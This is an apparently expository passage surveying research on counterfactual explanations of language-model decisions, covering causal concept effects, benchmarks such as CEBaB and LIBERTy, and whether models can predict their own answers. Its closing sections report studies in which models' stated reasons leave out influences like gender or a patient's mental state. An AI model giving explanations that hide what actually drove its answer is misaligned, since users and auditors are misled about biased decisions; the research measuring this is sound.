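Gat and colleagues illustrate the choice with a patient who writes to an online doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a dulled sense of taste. In their example, one disease causes both the cough and the dulled taste, and coughing can itself make the throat sore. An edit that tests how the cough affects a model's diagnosis should make the cough milder and leave the dulled taste unchanged. It should also leave the sore throat unchanged if the aim is to measure the direct effect, but the throat may improve along with the cough if the aim is to measure the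 total effect.

GPT-4 made the direct edits successfully in this example. When it could also change the sore throat, it made it milder in one edit and left it mostly unchanged in the other. Either could be realistic, since a milder cough doesn't always come with a milder sore throat. But Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may misjudge how often the two occur together, in which case even the average of many edits would be wrong.

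### Defining the effect of a concept

The causal concept effect makes the idea of a concept's influence exact. Let $C$ be the concept, $c$ its old value, $c'$ its new value and $f(x)$ the model's score for text $x$. The average effect over all texts and the individual effect for one text are

$$\text{CaCE}_f(C, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c)]$$

$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x, do(C = c')] - f(x)$$

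Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $do(C = c')$ means that someone sets the concept to $c'$ rather than selecting texts that already have that value. This rules out the error with schooling, because setting people's occupation would not change how much schooling they had. The individual effect also contains an average, because the hairdresser could have written her letter in many ways if she had been a bookkeeper.

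A tester estimates the individual effect by subtracting the original text's score from the edited text's score, and the average effect by averaging these differences over many texts. Suppose the occupation edit raises the hairdresser's score from 0.42 to 0.55, raises another applicant's from 0.80 to 0.82 and lowers a third's from 0.30 to 0.27, and only the hairdresser's decision changes. The individual effects are 0.13, 0.02 and −0.03, and their average is 0.04.

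The average effect of an edit can hide its effects on individual decisions. If changing the occupation raised half the scores by 0.20 and lowered the other half by 0.20, the average effect would be zero, even though the model used occupation in every decision.

### Order-faithfulness

Many explanation methods give scores that are not on the same scale as the model's output, so comparing those scores directly with causal effects makes no sense. Gat and colleagues ask only that a method get the ranking right. Let $S(f, C_1)$ be the score that a method gives to a change in concept $C_1$. The method is order-faithful for a pair of changes if

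$$\mathbb{E}[S(f, C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(f, C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \text{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

where the averages on the left are over all the datasets that the method might have received. If payment record, occupation and the word "van" had average effects of 0.29, 0.13 and 0.10, a method that scored them 9, 5 and 4 would pass. Flip rates can fail. If every letter scored 0.42 and each edit had the same effect on all of them, all three edits would have a flip rate of 100%.

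They consider this requirement necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient. It applies to averages, so a method can meet it and still rank the concepts wrongly for the hairdresser's letter. The ranking also depends on sign, so a change that lowers scores by 0.30 ranks below one that raises them by 0.01, although most people would call the first more important.

Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every process that might have produced the texts and for every pair of changes. They count a method as non-causal if it uses only existing texts, the model's outputs for them and labels for the concept in question. They prove that every such method ranks some pair of changes wrongly for some model after a slight modification of the process.

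A small example shows why the second part is true. Suppose that every existing letter from a hairdresser ends "Yours truly" and no other letter does. Model A ignores both the trade and the ending. Model B subtracts 0.2 for hairdressers and adds 0.2 for "Yours truly". The two models give the same score to every existing letter, so a non-causal method must explain them in the same way. But changing "hairdresser" to "bookkeeper" and keeping the ending has no effect on model A and raises model B's score by 0.2. If some other change raises both models' scores by 0.1, the method has to rank the two changes wrongly for at least one of the models. The published proof does this in general, with a hidden confounder in place of the ending. (Its formula has two signs the wrong way round, which increases an effect that it should decrease, but swapping them repairs the argument.)

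This is a strong reason to edit texts rather than just observe them, but it only proves that such cases can exist. It doesn't show that any particular highlighting method gives a wrong ranking for any particular bank's model. Matching, which Gat and colleagues count as a counterfactual method, would also fail in this example. It compares a text with a similar existing one, and no existing letter from a bookkeeper ends "Yours truly".

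### How far the theorem applies to real edits

The first part of the theorem depends on what counts as an approximate counterfactual. Let $x^*$ be the true counterfactual, the text as it would have been if only the concept and its consequences had changed. In the proof, an edited text $\tilde{x}$ qualifies if

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x^*) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0.$$

The proof assumes that any errors the edit causes in the model's score average out to zero. The method's expected score then equals the causal concept effect, so ordering by either gives the same result. The proof depends almost entirely on this assumption and doesn't show that a real text generator satisfies it.

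There is good evidence that a model asked to change one feature of a text sometimes changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review in the full set started with a vowel, and nothing else. The first letter should have almost no effect on the score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. When it rewrote one review to start with a consonant, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. This edit makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but the typos caused the difference. Over the whole set, the false effect grew as the researchers added more typos.

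Averaging the results of several edits of each text, as Gat and colleagues recommend, reduces random errors but wouldn't remove the effect of corrections like these. A generator that always fixes typos will fix them in every version, pushing the score the same way each time. The error also depends on the model under study. The same edits could satisfy the assumption for a bank's model that ignores spelling but violate it for one that penalises mistakes.

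A biased generator can still give the right ranking. Suppose two concepts have true average effects of 0.13 and 0.10. If the generator's polishing adds 0.05 to both estimates, they become 0.18 and 0.15, and the order is correct. If it adds 0.05 only to the second, the estimates are 0.13 and 0.15, and the order is wrong. The ranking stays correct as long as the two biases differ by less than the two effects do. Large differences between concepts are therefore safer to report than small ones.

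Reber and colleagues propose correcting for this by rewriting every text twice. In the hairdresser example, the generator would make her a bookkeeper, then rewrite that version to make her a hairdresser again. The tester compares the two rewritten letters and ignores the original. When GPT-4o rewrote the film review a second time so that it started with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the measured effect was correctly zero.

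The correction is sure to work if the generator's side changes don't depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. A generator that made bookkeepers sound more formal than hairdressers would break the first condition. The OR rule could break the second, because if an edit to the payment record also changed what the letter says about income, the effect of one change would depend on the other.

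So experiments are needed to determine whether edits reveal a model's true ranking of concepts, and the answer may vary with the generator, the model and the texts. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that language models edit by rules of thumb that may not match the process that produced the original text. The next section covers their tests and those of Gat and colleagues.

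### The model and the world

Even a perfect estimate of a causal concept effect describes the model, not the borrowers. In one of Toker and colleagues' datasets, people describe their symptoms and a model predicts the disease. Removing a headache from the description may change the prediction, but the patient still has the same disease, because the disease causes the headache and not the reverse. Similarly, deleting the missed payment from the hairdresser's letter may flip the model's decision without making her any more likely to repay. This is one reason an edit can be valid without being good advice.

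A badly trained model may also ignore missed payments, even if they are a strong sign that a borrower will default. Removing a missed payment would then have no effect on the model's output, and an explanation that reported this would be faithful to the model.

Testers still need subject knowledge to decide what an edit should hold fixed. For example, judging whether a milder cough means a milder sore throat takes medical knowledge. Gat and colleagues expect an expert to draw a diagram of such relationships before anyone edits a text. If the expert gets a relationship wrong, the tester may report a direct effect as the total effect, or vice versa, even if every score is correct.

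## How accurate are counterfactual methods when the true effects are known?

We don't have the letter the hairdresser would have written as a bookkeeper, so we can't measure how much an edited version of her letter differs from it. Reber and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their rewritten reviews, where judging quality is subjective because there is no ground truth.

For each original text, a benchmark provides a reference counterfactual, which counts as the correct version of that text with one concept changed. The tester runs the model on both texts and treats the difference in output as the true effect. An explanation method then estimates that effect without access to the reference, and the tester measures the error in the estimate.

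### How to score an estimate

Suppose a model reads the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and gives probabilities for bad, middling and good ratings. In the reference counterfactual, the waiter is friendly. A method under test produces its own version.

| Text | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reference counterfactual | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
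| The method's version | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The true effect of better service is $r = (-0.2, -0.3, +0.5)$, and the method's estimate is $e = (-0.1, -0.2, +0.3)$. Researchers compare the two in three ways:

$$\|r - e\|, \qquad 1 - \frac{r \cdot e}{\|r\|\,\|e\|}, \qquad \big|\,\|r\| - \|e\|\,\big|$$

The left-hand measure is the ordinary distance between the effects, here 0.24. The middle measure compares only their directions and gives 0.003, and the right-hand measure compares only their sizes and gives 0.24. So this method found which ratings become more likely, but underestimated the change by about 40%. The error figures below are averages of these three measures. Zero is perfect, but the average has no natural unit, so a figure like 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing the score for guessing.

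### Restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) was the first large benchmark of this kind. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews from the restaurant site OpenTable, changing one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned and keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

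The workers also rated each text overall from one to five stars, so the benchmark can be used to compare readers with models. Changing the service from bad to good raised the workers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average but raised a BERT classifier's ratings by 1.42, which is the effect a faithful explanation of the classifier has to report.

Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods, four of which needed access to the model's internals or training, with a simple matching baseline. To estimate how better service would change the model's output for a review, the baseline picks another real review that has good service and the same labels for food, ambiance and noise, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. The reviews need not have anything else in common. Only two of the six methods equalled this baseline on any of the three measures.

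### Writing the counterfactual or finding one

The next year, Gat and colleagues used the same reviews to compare two ways of getting a counterfactual without access to the model's internals.

The generation method asks a language model to write the counterfactual. The prompt names the concept to change, its new value, and the confounders to hold fixed. When the concept is service in a restaurant review, the confounders are the other three aspects, since a well-run restaurant is likely to have both good food and good service. The prompt doesn't hold the star rating fixed, because the rating should change with the service.

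Matching looks for a suitable text among existing ones. An encoder, a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, makes the texts comparable. The match for text $x$ is the candidate with the new concept value $c'$ whose list is most similar:

$$m(x) = \arg\max_{x' :\, C(x') = c'} \; \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

The estimated effect is then $f(m(x)) - f(x)$. For the lobster review, Gat and colleagues give "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" as an acceptable match. It has the right values for food, ambiance and service but describes a different meal.

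An ordinary encoder may rate two reviews as similar because both mention lobster. Gat and colleagues therefore trained their own encoder to rank ChatGPT's edits of the original review first, then real reviews with the right aspects, then edits that changed the wrong aspect, and finally everything else. Matching requires ChatGPT only during training, so explaining 100 texts took 0.27 seconds, compared with 245 seconds when ChatGPT wrote an edit for each.

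They tested 24 interventions (six changes of value for each of the four aspects) on five models that rated the reviews. Three were small classifiers trained for the task and two were Llama 2 chatbots. The table gives each method's average error using one counterfactual per review and averaging over ten.

| Method | One counterfactual | Ten counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
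| Generated by ChatGPT, with three worked examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Generated by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted aspects, as in CEBaB | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits had less than half the error of random matches, while the best matching method reduced that error by only about a fifth. Averaging improved every method, and averaging over ten random reviews was almost as accurate as using the single best match.

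Matching did badly mainly because the candidates came from only about 730 reviews, and few real reviews differ from another in just one aspect. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, the error of their matching method dropped to 0.09. This test isn't realistic, since anyone who had those texts wouldn't need an estimate, but it shows that the encoder could pick out a good counterfactual when there was one.

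They concluded that generated edits were the best available explanations for black-box models, and called for harder benchmarks that would show where language models get causes wrong.

### Texts with a known origin

Toker and colleagues built such a benchmark, LIBERTy. They argued that the crowdworkers' edits in CEBaB are also guesses, because a worker can make a review praise the service but can't know what that diner would have written if the service had been better. They designed the process that generates LIBERTy's texts, so they can rerun it with one concept changed.

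The process is a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each concept from its causes and random noise. GPT-4o then turns the concept values into a text, using a persona with a few facts about the writer's life and a template that sets the structure. The personas and templates make the texts more varied. GPT-4o always picks the most probable next word, so chance plays no part in the wording.

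The three datasets contain texts that average 310 to 350 words. In one, nurses talk to a human resources officer, and the model under study predicts whether they will experience violence at work. In another, patients describe symptoms on a forum, and the model chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The third consists of personal statements from job applicants, whom the model rates.

One of the published examples is an interview with James, a 43-year-old African American nurse on a psychiatric ward. To find out what the interview would have been like if James were a woman, Toker and colleagues follow a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The equation for a nurse's department is

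$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D)$$

where $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $R$ is a code for race (0 for James), and $\varepsilon_D$ is noise. A result of 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry.

1. **Abduction** recovers the noise behind the original text. Suppose it was 0.8. For James, the sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. In real life nobody could know this noise, but here the program recorded it, along with the persona and template.
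2. **Action** sets $G$ to 0 and leaves the noise alone.
3. **Prediction** recomputes everything that depends on gender. The department is now 0 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the woman works in intensive care. Her licence and seniority also depend on gender, but they come out the same as James's. GPT-4o then writes her interview from the new values, with the same persona and template.

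The true effect of gender is the model's output for her interview minus its output for his. This is a total effect because it includes the change of department. In the equation for violence, gender and department both have a weight of 0.5, so moving from psychiatry to intensive care lowers her risk score by as much as the change of gender itself.

A language model that edits James's interview has to infer all this. Toker and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro and specified which concepts were confounders, to be kept fixed, and which were mediators that gender might affect, but they didn't give it the equations. If Gemini makes James a woman but leaves her on the psychiatric ward, the edit misses any effect that the department has on the model.

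### The reversal

Toker and colleagues compared these edits with five kinds of matching. The best kind of matching used an encoder trained to predict each dataset's outcome, such as the disease. They tested the methods on three small models trained on the data, and on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which they prompted without training.

They also reported a score for order-faithfulness. The previous section defined this as a yes-or-no property of average effects, but their score applies to individual texts. For each text and each pair of changes, they subtracted one true effect from the other, did the same with the method's estimates, and calculated the fraction of classes in which the signs agreed. Suppose the true effects of changing gender and changing age differ by (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1) across three classes, and the method's estimates give (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3). The signs agree for two of the three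 classes, so the score is 0.67. A perfect method would score 1, and random guessing about 0.5.

| Texts | Generated edits: error | Generated edits: order | Best matching: error | Best matching: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse interviews | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Disease descriptions | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Job applications | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

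Generated edits were clearly more accurate than matching on CEBaB. Here they had a larger error than matching and ranked pairs of changes no better than chance. Even matching with a general-purpose encoder not trained on the task did better, with an error of 0.49 and an order score of 0.65.

The score of 0.36 on disease descriptions is worse than chance, which inaccuracy alone would not usually explain. The score was between 0.46 and 0.48 for the three small models, 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for Llama. Ties may explain the low scores. If two edits both leave the model's output unchanged, the estimated difference is zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative sign.

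When GPT-4o rated the job applications, generated edits had a lower error than the best matching method (0.43 against 0.50), although matching still ranked the changes slightly better. Matching had its greatest advantage with DeBERTa, a small classifier, where its error was 0.16, compared with an average of 0.48 for GPT-4o. The encoder was itself a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same outcomes, so it probably relied on much the same features of a text as the model it was explaining.

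### Why did the result change?

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB tested the wrong thing. Its references are human edits, and a language model edits a short review roughly as a crowdworker does, so a low error shows that the two edit alike. In LIBERTy, an edit has to match the result of a causal process, and a language model's heuristics may not be enough for that.

An earlier result from Gat and colleagues fits this account. Their second benchmark, built from tweets, used references that changed the writer's apparent age, gender or job. Generated edits again had a lower error than the best matching method, 0.39 against 0.59. But GPT-4 had written the references by editing, and ChatGPT wrote the edits under test, so the benchmark again compared edits with edits. Matching was also at a disadvantage because its candidates were all tweets on other subjects.

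The disease results fit less well with the explanation that edits failed because Gemini lacked information about what else should change. If that were the reason, edits should do worst where one change leads to many others. Gemini's edits instead did worst on the disease texts, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom. To remove a patient's dizziness correctly, for example, Gemini only had to remove the dizziness. Its edits did best on the nurse interviews, which have longer chains of causes.

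The wording of the interviews may be the cause. In the published interviews, the woman differs from James in ways that no equation requires. The human resources officer greets him by name but doesn't use a name for her. He trained as a registered nurse before moving to a more junior licence, while she chose the junior licence to start work quickly. The questions also come in a different order. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the process, so any influence these details have on the model is part of the "true" effect of gender.

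Such details would hurt every method if they were random. But GPT-4o's writing may have consistent patterns, such as describing a mild symptom in a certain way or treating intensive care differently. Matched texts would share those patterns because GPT-4o wrote them too, while Gemini's edits would not. This is the main reason to doubt that matching's lead would be as large on texts written by people. The matching methods also learned from 500 examples of the process, while Gemini was given only the text to be edited.

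Part of this advantage is fair, because a bank's old letters come from the same kinds of people as its new ones. If bookkeepers write more formally than hairdressers, matching will pick that up. But real applicants also differ in many ways that nobody has labelled. LIBERTy's texts depend on at most nine listed concepts, apart from the persona and template, which the program picks independently of those concepts' values, so it is unusually easy to find a text that is comparable in every relevant way.

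The comparison was slightly unfair to generation in other ways, but not by enough to explain the gap. Matching averaged the results of three texts, while Toker and colleagues describe no such averaging for the generated edits. On CEBaB, though, averaging even ten edits lowered the error by only 0.02 to 0.04. Toker and colleagues also chose a prompt that separated confounders from mediators, calling it the best of four. In their own trial on job applications, a prompt that listed all the other concepts had a slightly lower error, 0.54 instead of 0.57. A newer model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from 2024, might lower the error further.

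The references also have flaws. Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to check a sample, and these reviewers found the texts fluent and the counterfactuals plausible, with an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. But in the job applications, only 85% of the concept values were stated in the text or could be inferred from it. If a reference text omits the applicant's new qualification, the measured effect of that qualification is too small.

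So each benchmark favours the method whose texts most resemble its references. The reversal is good evidence that generated edits don't work as well on longer texts as on short reviews, but weaker evidence that matching is better in general. A bank could use both methods on its own letters and treat a concept's effect as uncertain when the results conflict. The hairdresser has no archive to search, so she can only use edits.

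### Race, gender and age

Reference counterfactuals also show directly how strongly a concept affects a model's answers. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities the model gives each possible answer. Half of this sum is the amount of probability that moved between answers.

Changing the applicant's gender moved about 10 percentage points of probability in GPT-4o's ratings of job applications, a score of 0.21. The three models trained on the data scored between 0.36 and 0.43. GPT-4o and Llama were also less sensitive to race and age than those three models. Toker and colleagues suspect that this is because of deliberate efforts to reduce bias late in GPT-4o's and Llama's training.

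Their other results make this less convincing. In the nurse interviews, Llama scored between 0.21 and 0.23 for every concept, including department and seniority, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-4o reacted strongly to race in those interviews, scoring 0.72, the highest of the five models and well above the 0.48 that the causal model implies. The trained models had learned from data in which demographic concepts affect the outcome, so unsurprisingly they often reacted more than models without that training.

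The scores reflect total effects, so none of them measures discrimination on its own. In the job applications, race affects education, so a model that ignored race but valued degrees would still appear sensitive to race.

The explanation methods could also have led an auditor to overlook race. The three concepts with the largest true effects on GPT-4o's ratings were work experience, education and race. The best matching method and the generated edits both put work experience and education in their top three, but matching listed age instead of race, and the edits listed socioeconomic status.

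## Can a language model say what would have changed its own answer?

When the bank uses a prompted language model, the loan officer can ask the model itself how the hairdresser's letter would have had to differ for the answer to be "approve", without needing a separate program to edit the letter. The reply is a self-generated counterfactual, a counterfactual explanation that a language model writes about its own answer. It takes seconds to get, and because the same model made the decision, people may assume the explanation is correct.

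### Checking the reply in a new conversation

When a language model says what would have changed its answer, it is making a claim about its own behaviour, so anyone who can run the model can test it. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) give an example in which Llama 2 judged a biology graduate's CV unsuitable for a senior software job. When they asked for an edit of five words or fewer that would make it answer "yes", it changed the degree to computer science. They then started a new conversation, pasted in the edited CV and repeated the original question. The new conversation matters because the request for an edit had named "yes" as the goal, which alone might have led the model to give that answer in the old one. The model now answered "yes", so the edit was valid.

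Madsen and colleagues ran this check on models from 2023. Llama 2 and Mistral consistently produced valid edits only for film reviews, and Falcon did badly on all four tasks. Even a valid edit doesn't show that a model has any information about itself. They note that if a model imitates people well enough in both classifying and editing texts, its edits will match its own classifications. Most people would expect a review to become positive if "dull" became "gripping", so a model can pass this test using general knowledge of film reviews.

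Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried harder tasks with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their six datasets has 70 imagined decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or provide medical treatment. On this dataset, five of the models wrote valid edits 84% to 90% of the time, and the other two did so 33% and 37% of the time. Another dataset describes people from the US census and asks whether they earn more than $50,000. Six models could do this task at all, and their rates ranged from 6% to 100%.

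On school mathematics problems, no model exceeded 13%. In one case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was asked to change a problem about a box of sweets so that its answer became 25. It changed one of the weights in the problem, which made the correct answer 22. When given the changed problem in a new conversation, the model answered 26.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also repeated the check with the earlier conversation still in view. A Mistral model's rate rose from 0% to 86% on the mathematics problems and from 53% to 99% on the census descriptions, while the larger Llama model's rate fell from 90% to 77% on the loan and treatment decisions. The edits were the same both times, so the earlier conversation must have made the difference. A loan officer who asks "So would you approve this version?" in the same chat window may therefore get a "yes" that a new conversation would not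 give.

In their main results, the larger model of a family had the higher rate of valid edits in 12 of 18 comparisons, which doesn't support their claim that smaller models tend to produce more valid edits. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and pairs of sentences, and found that validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The largest models reached between 82% and 96%.

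In another test, each model had to name the words behind its decision and then edit only those. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters working on film reviews, this raised the share of changes that fell on words people had marked as evidence from 43% to 60%, but cut the share of valid edits from 92% to 82%. The edits looked more like the reasons a sensible person would give, but they described the model's behaviour less well.

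### Asking for the smallest change

Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal edits and mostly got small ones, but they couldn't tell whether a smaller edit would also have worked. Finding out would require running the model on every possible review. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using inputs so simple that they could list all of them.

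Mayne and colleagues' income dataset combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people, and the model has to say whether each one earns more than $50,000. The second dataset has 1,600 houses, described by floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model has to say whether each price exceeds $1.5 million. The third has 1,936 patients, described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the model has to say whether each one has heart disease. Mayne and colleagues turned each row of these tables into a short English description and ran every model on every description. They could then look up whether any edit was valid and which valid edit was closest to the original.

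The study tested seven models: Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. After each decision, the model received a plain prompt to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer. In a separate run, it received a minimal prompt to make the smallest such revision, with instructions for measuring its size.

The drop in validity from 97% to 36% mentioned earlier was on the income data. Across the three datasets, the models found the closest valid case 2.89% of the time with the plain prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. The table gives averages over the seven models.

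| Data | Prompt | Valid edits | Excess distance of valid edits | Closest valid case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Plain | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Minimal | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Plain | 95.6% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | Minimal | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Plain | 97.9% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Minimal | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

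Excess distance is how much further an edit went than it had to. It uses Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results over the $p$ features:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

In the income data, ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, and the 24 levels of education are 23 steps apart. Take an invented 30-year-old with an associate's degree, a two-year college qualification, whom the model places below $50,000. Suppose that the closest person it places above is also 30 but has a bachelor's degree, one step up. The model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a master's degree, two steps up. If this edit is valid, the calculation is

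$$d_{\text{proposed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{15}{79} + \tfrac{2}{23}\right) = 0.138, \qquad d_{\text{closest}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0 + \tfrac{1}{23}\right) = 0.022$$

and the excess distance is 0.138 − 0.022 = 0.116. That is close to the average for the plain prompt. This measure counts one step of education as equal to about three and a half years of age, which few people choosing a course would agree with, but the models had the rule in front of them when they answered the minimal prompt.

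With the plain prompt, many edits changed the input as much as the data allowed. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its edits described the same house, with the maximum value for every feature: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That edit is valid, but the owner can learn almost nothing from it about the point at which the model starts to value a house above $1.5 million.

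Most of the minimal prompt's edits did not change the model's answer. This is a more harmful kind of error, because an applicant who received such an edit from a bank could make the change it described and be refused again. The low excess distances for this prompt cover only the edits that worked, and those often came from cases already near the decision boundary.

### Why the small edits failed

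Unstable decisions explain few of the failed edits. If a model's decisions changed with every rewording of a question, an edit would have no fixed boundary to cross. But when Mayne and colleagues gave Llama 50 versions of the income question, 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these failures either, at least for the stronger models. Given a house and four alternatives, o3 picked the nearest alternative every time, and both DeepSeek models did so in more than 98% of trials. Yet about 60% of o3's small edits to the house data failed. In tests with Llama, changing the distance measure or the prompt's wording made little difference.

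The most likely cause is that the models didn't predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before giving its edits of the house data. In these samples, the model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict how it would judge the edited house, and it often wrote as if another model would make the decision. When they gave it a six-step plan that included predicting its own answer, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

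These results are compatible with the high rates that Kalyvas and colleagues found. General knowledge is enough to turn a bad review into a good one, since almost any reader would agree on which words to change. But a model needs information about its own behavior to predict whether it would place a 33-year-old with a bachelor's degree above or below $50,000.

A loan decision requires knowing both which direction a change should go and how large it must be. Any competent model could guess that a clean payment record would help the hairdresser, but it could not guess that two missed payments would be acceptable and three would be too many. So a model's suggestion about the direction of a change deserves more trust than its suggestion about the amount.

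The experiment's inputs were tables put into words, with at most four features, while a real letter has many more facts and many ways to phrase them. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on richer inputs, but they didn't test this. Newer models have since replaced all seven models tested, so the percentages may not describe current ones. Among the seven, though, general ability had no clear relationship with performance on this task.

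### Do the stated reasons match the effects of edits?

People ask a model why it gave an answer more often than they ask what would have changed that answer. The model gives reasons in ordinary prose, and researchers can test whether those reasons mattered by editing the input.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) builds on a test that Atanasova and colleagues devised in 2023. A tester inserts a word into a text and runs the model again. If the answer changes but the model's new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails the test.

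In one of their examples, a Qwen model had to judge whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. In the text, the man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building. The model gave a 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the matter. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", its answer switched to the man being outdoors, with 93.8% probability. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of the colour, which was the only change to the text.

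A model can get a perfect score on Atanasova's test by repeating the whole text as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure whether explanations mention inserted words more often when those words changed the answer. Their simplest measure, the phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

Suppose that a tester inserts 100 words and 10 of them change the answer. A model that writes long explanations mentions 6 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 harmless words. The correlation is

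$$\phi = \frac{6 \times 72 - 4 \times 18}{\sqrt{10 \times 90 \times 24 \times 76}} = 0.28$$

where 72 is the number of harmless words left out, 4 is the number of decisive words left out, and the square root contains the four totals. A terser model mentions only 3 of the 10 decisive words and 2 of the harmless ones.

| Explanations | Decisive words mentioned | Harmless words mentioned | Atanasova's test | phi-CCT |
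|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 6 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 60% | 0.28 |
| Short | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 30% | 0.38 |
| Whole text repeated | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | no credit |

The short explanations get a higher correlation, even though they leave out most of the decisive words, meaning those that changed the answer. Decisive words are rare, so mentioning harmless ones lowers the correlation a lot. In one of the real datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a large Qwen model. Siegel and colleagues therefore added another measure. They ask each model for explanations of several lengths and check how well it separates decisive words from harmless ones across all the lengths.

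They tested 75 models from 13 families. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations by the new measure, and models that did better at the tasks also scored better on every measure. These results are encouraging, but the tasks were common-sense questions, where a good model's real reasons are probably also the ones that sound best. Siegel and colleagues warn that results from ordinary tasks could overstate faithfulness if models tend to leave out reasons that people would disapprove of. They cite work on hiring, loan and university admission decisions in which eight models left influences such as gender, race and formal writing out of their explanations. The occupation edit to the hairdresser's letter would be another example.

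### Reasons that never appear

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) looked for such omissions by testing whole concepts instead of single words. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender.

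Their method gives each concept two scores. The first is its causal effect, which is how much the model's distribution of answers over 50 runs changes when GPT-4o edits the question to change or remove the concept. They measure this change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The second score is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across the concepts in a question, so it is high when explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer.

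They applied this to 30 questions from a medical licensing exam, each describing a patient. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. One question concerned a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, refused hospital meals and insisted that she was fat. For Claude, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. A doctor who relied on them would have checked less influential parts of the record. All of the explanations cited her vital signs (0.07), and 96% cited her refusal of treatment (0.10).

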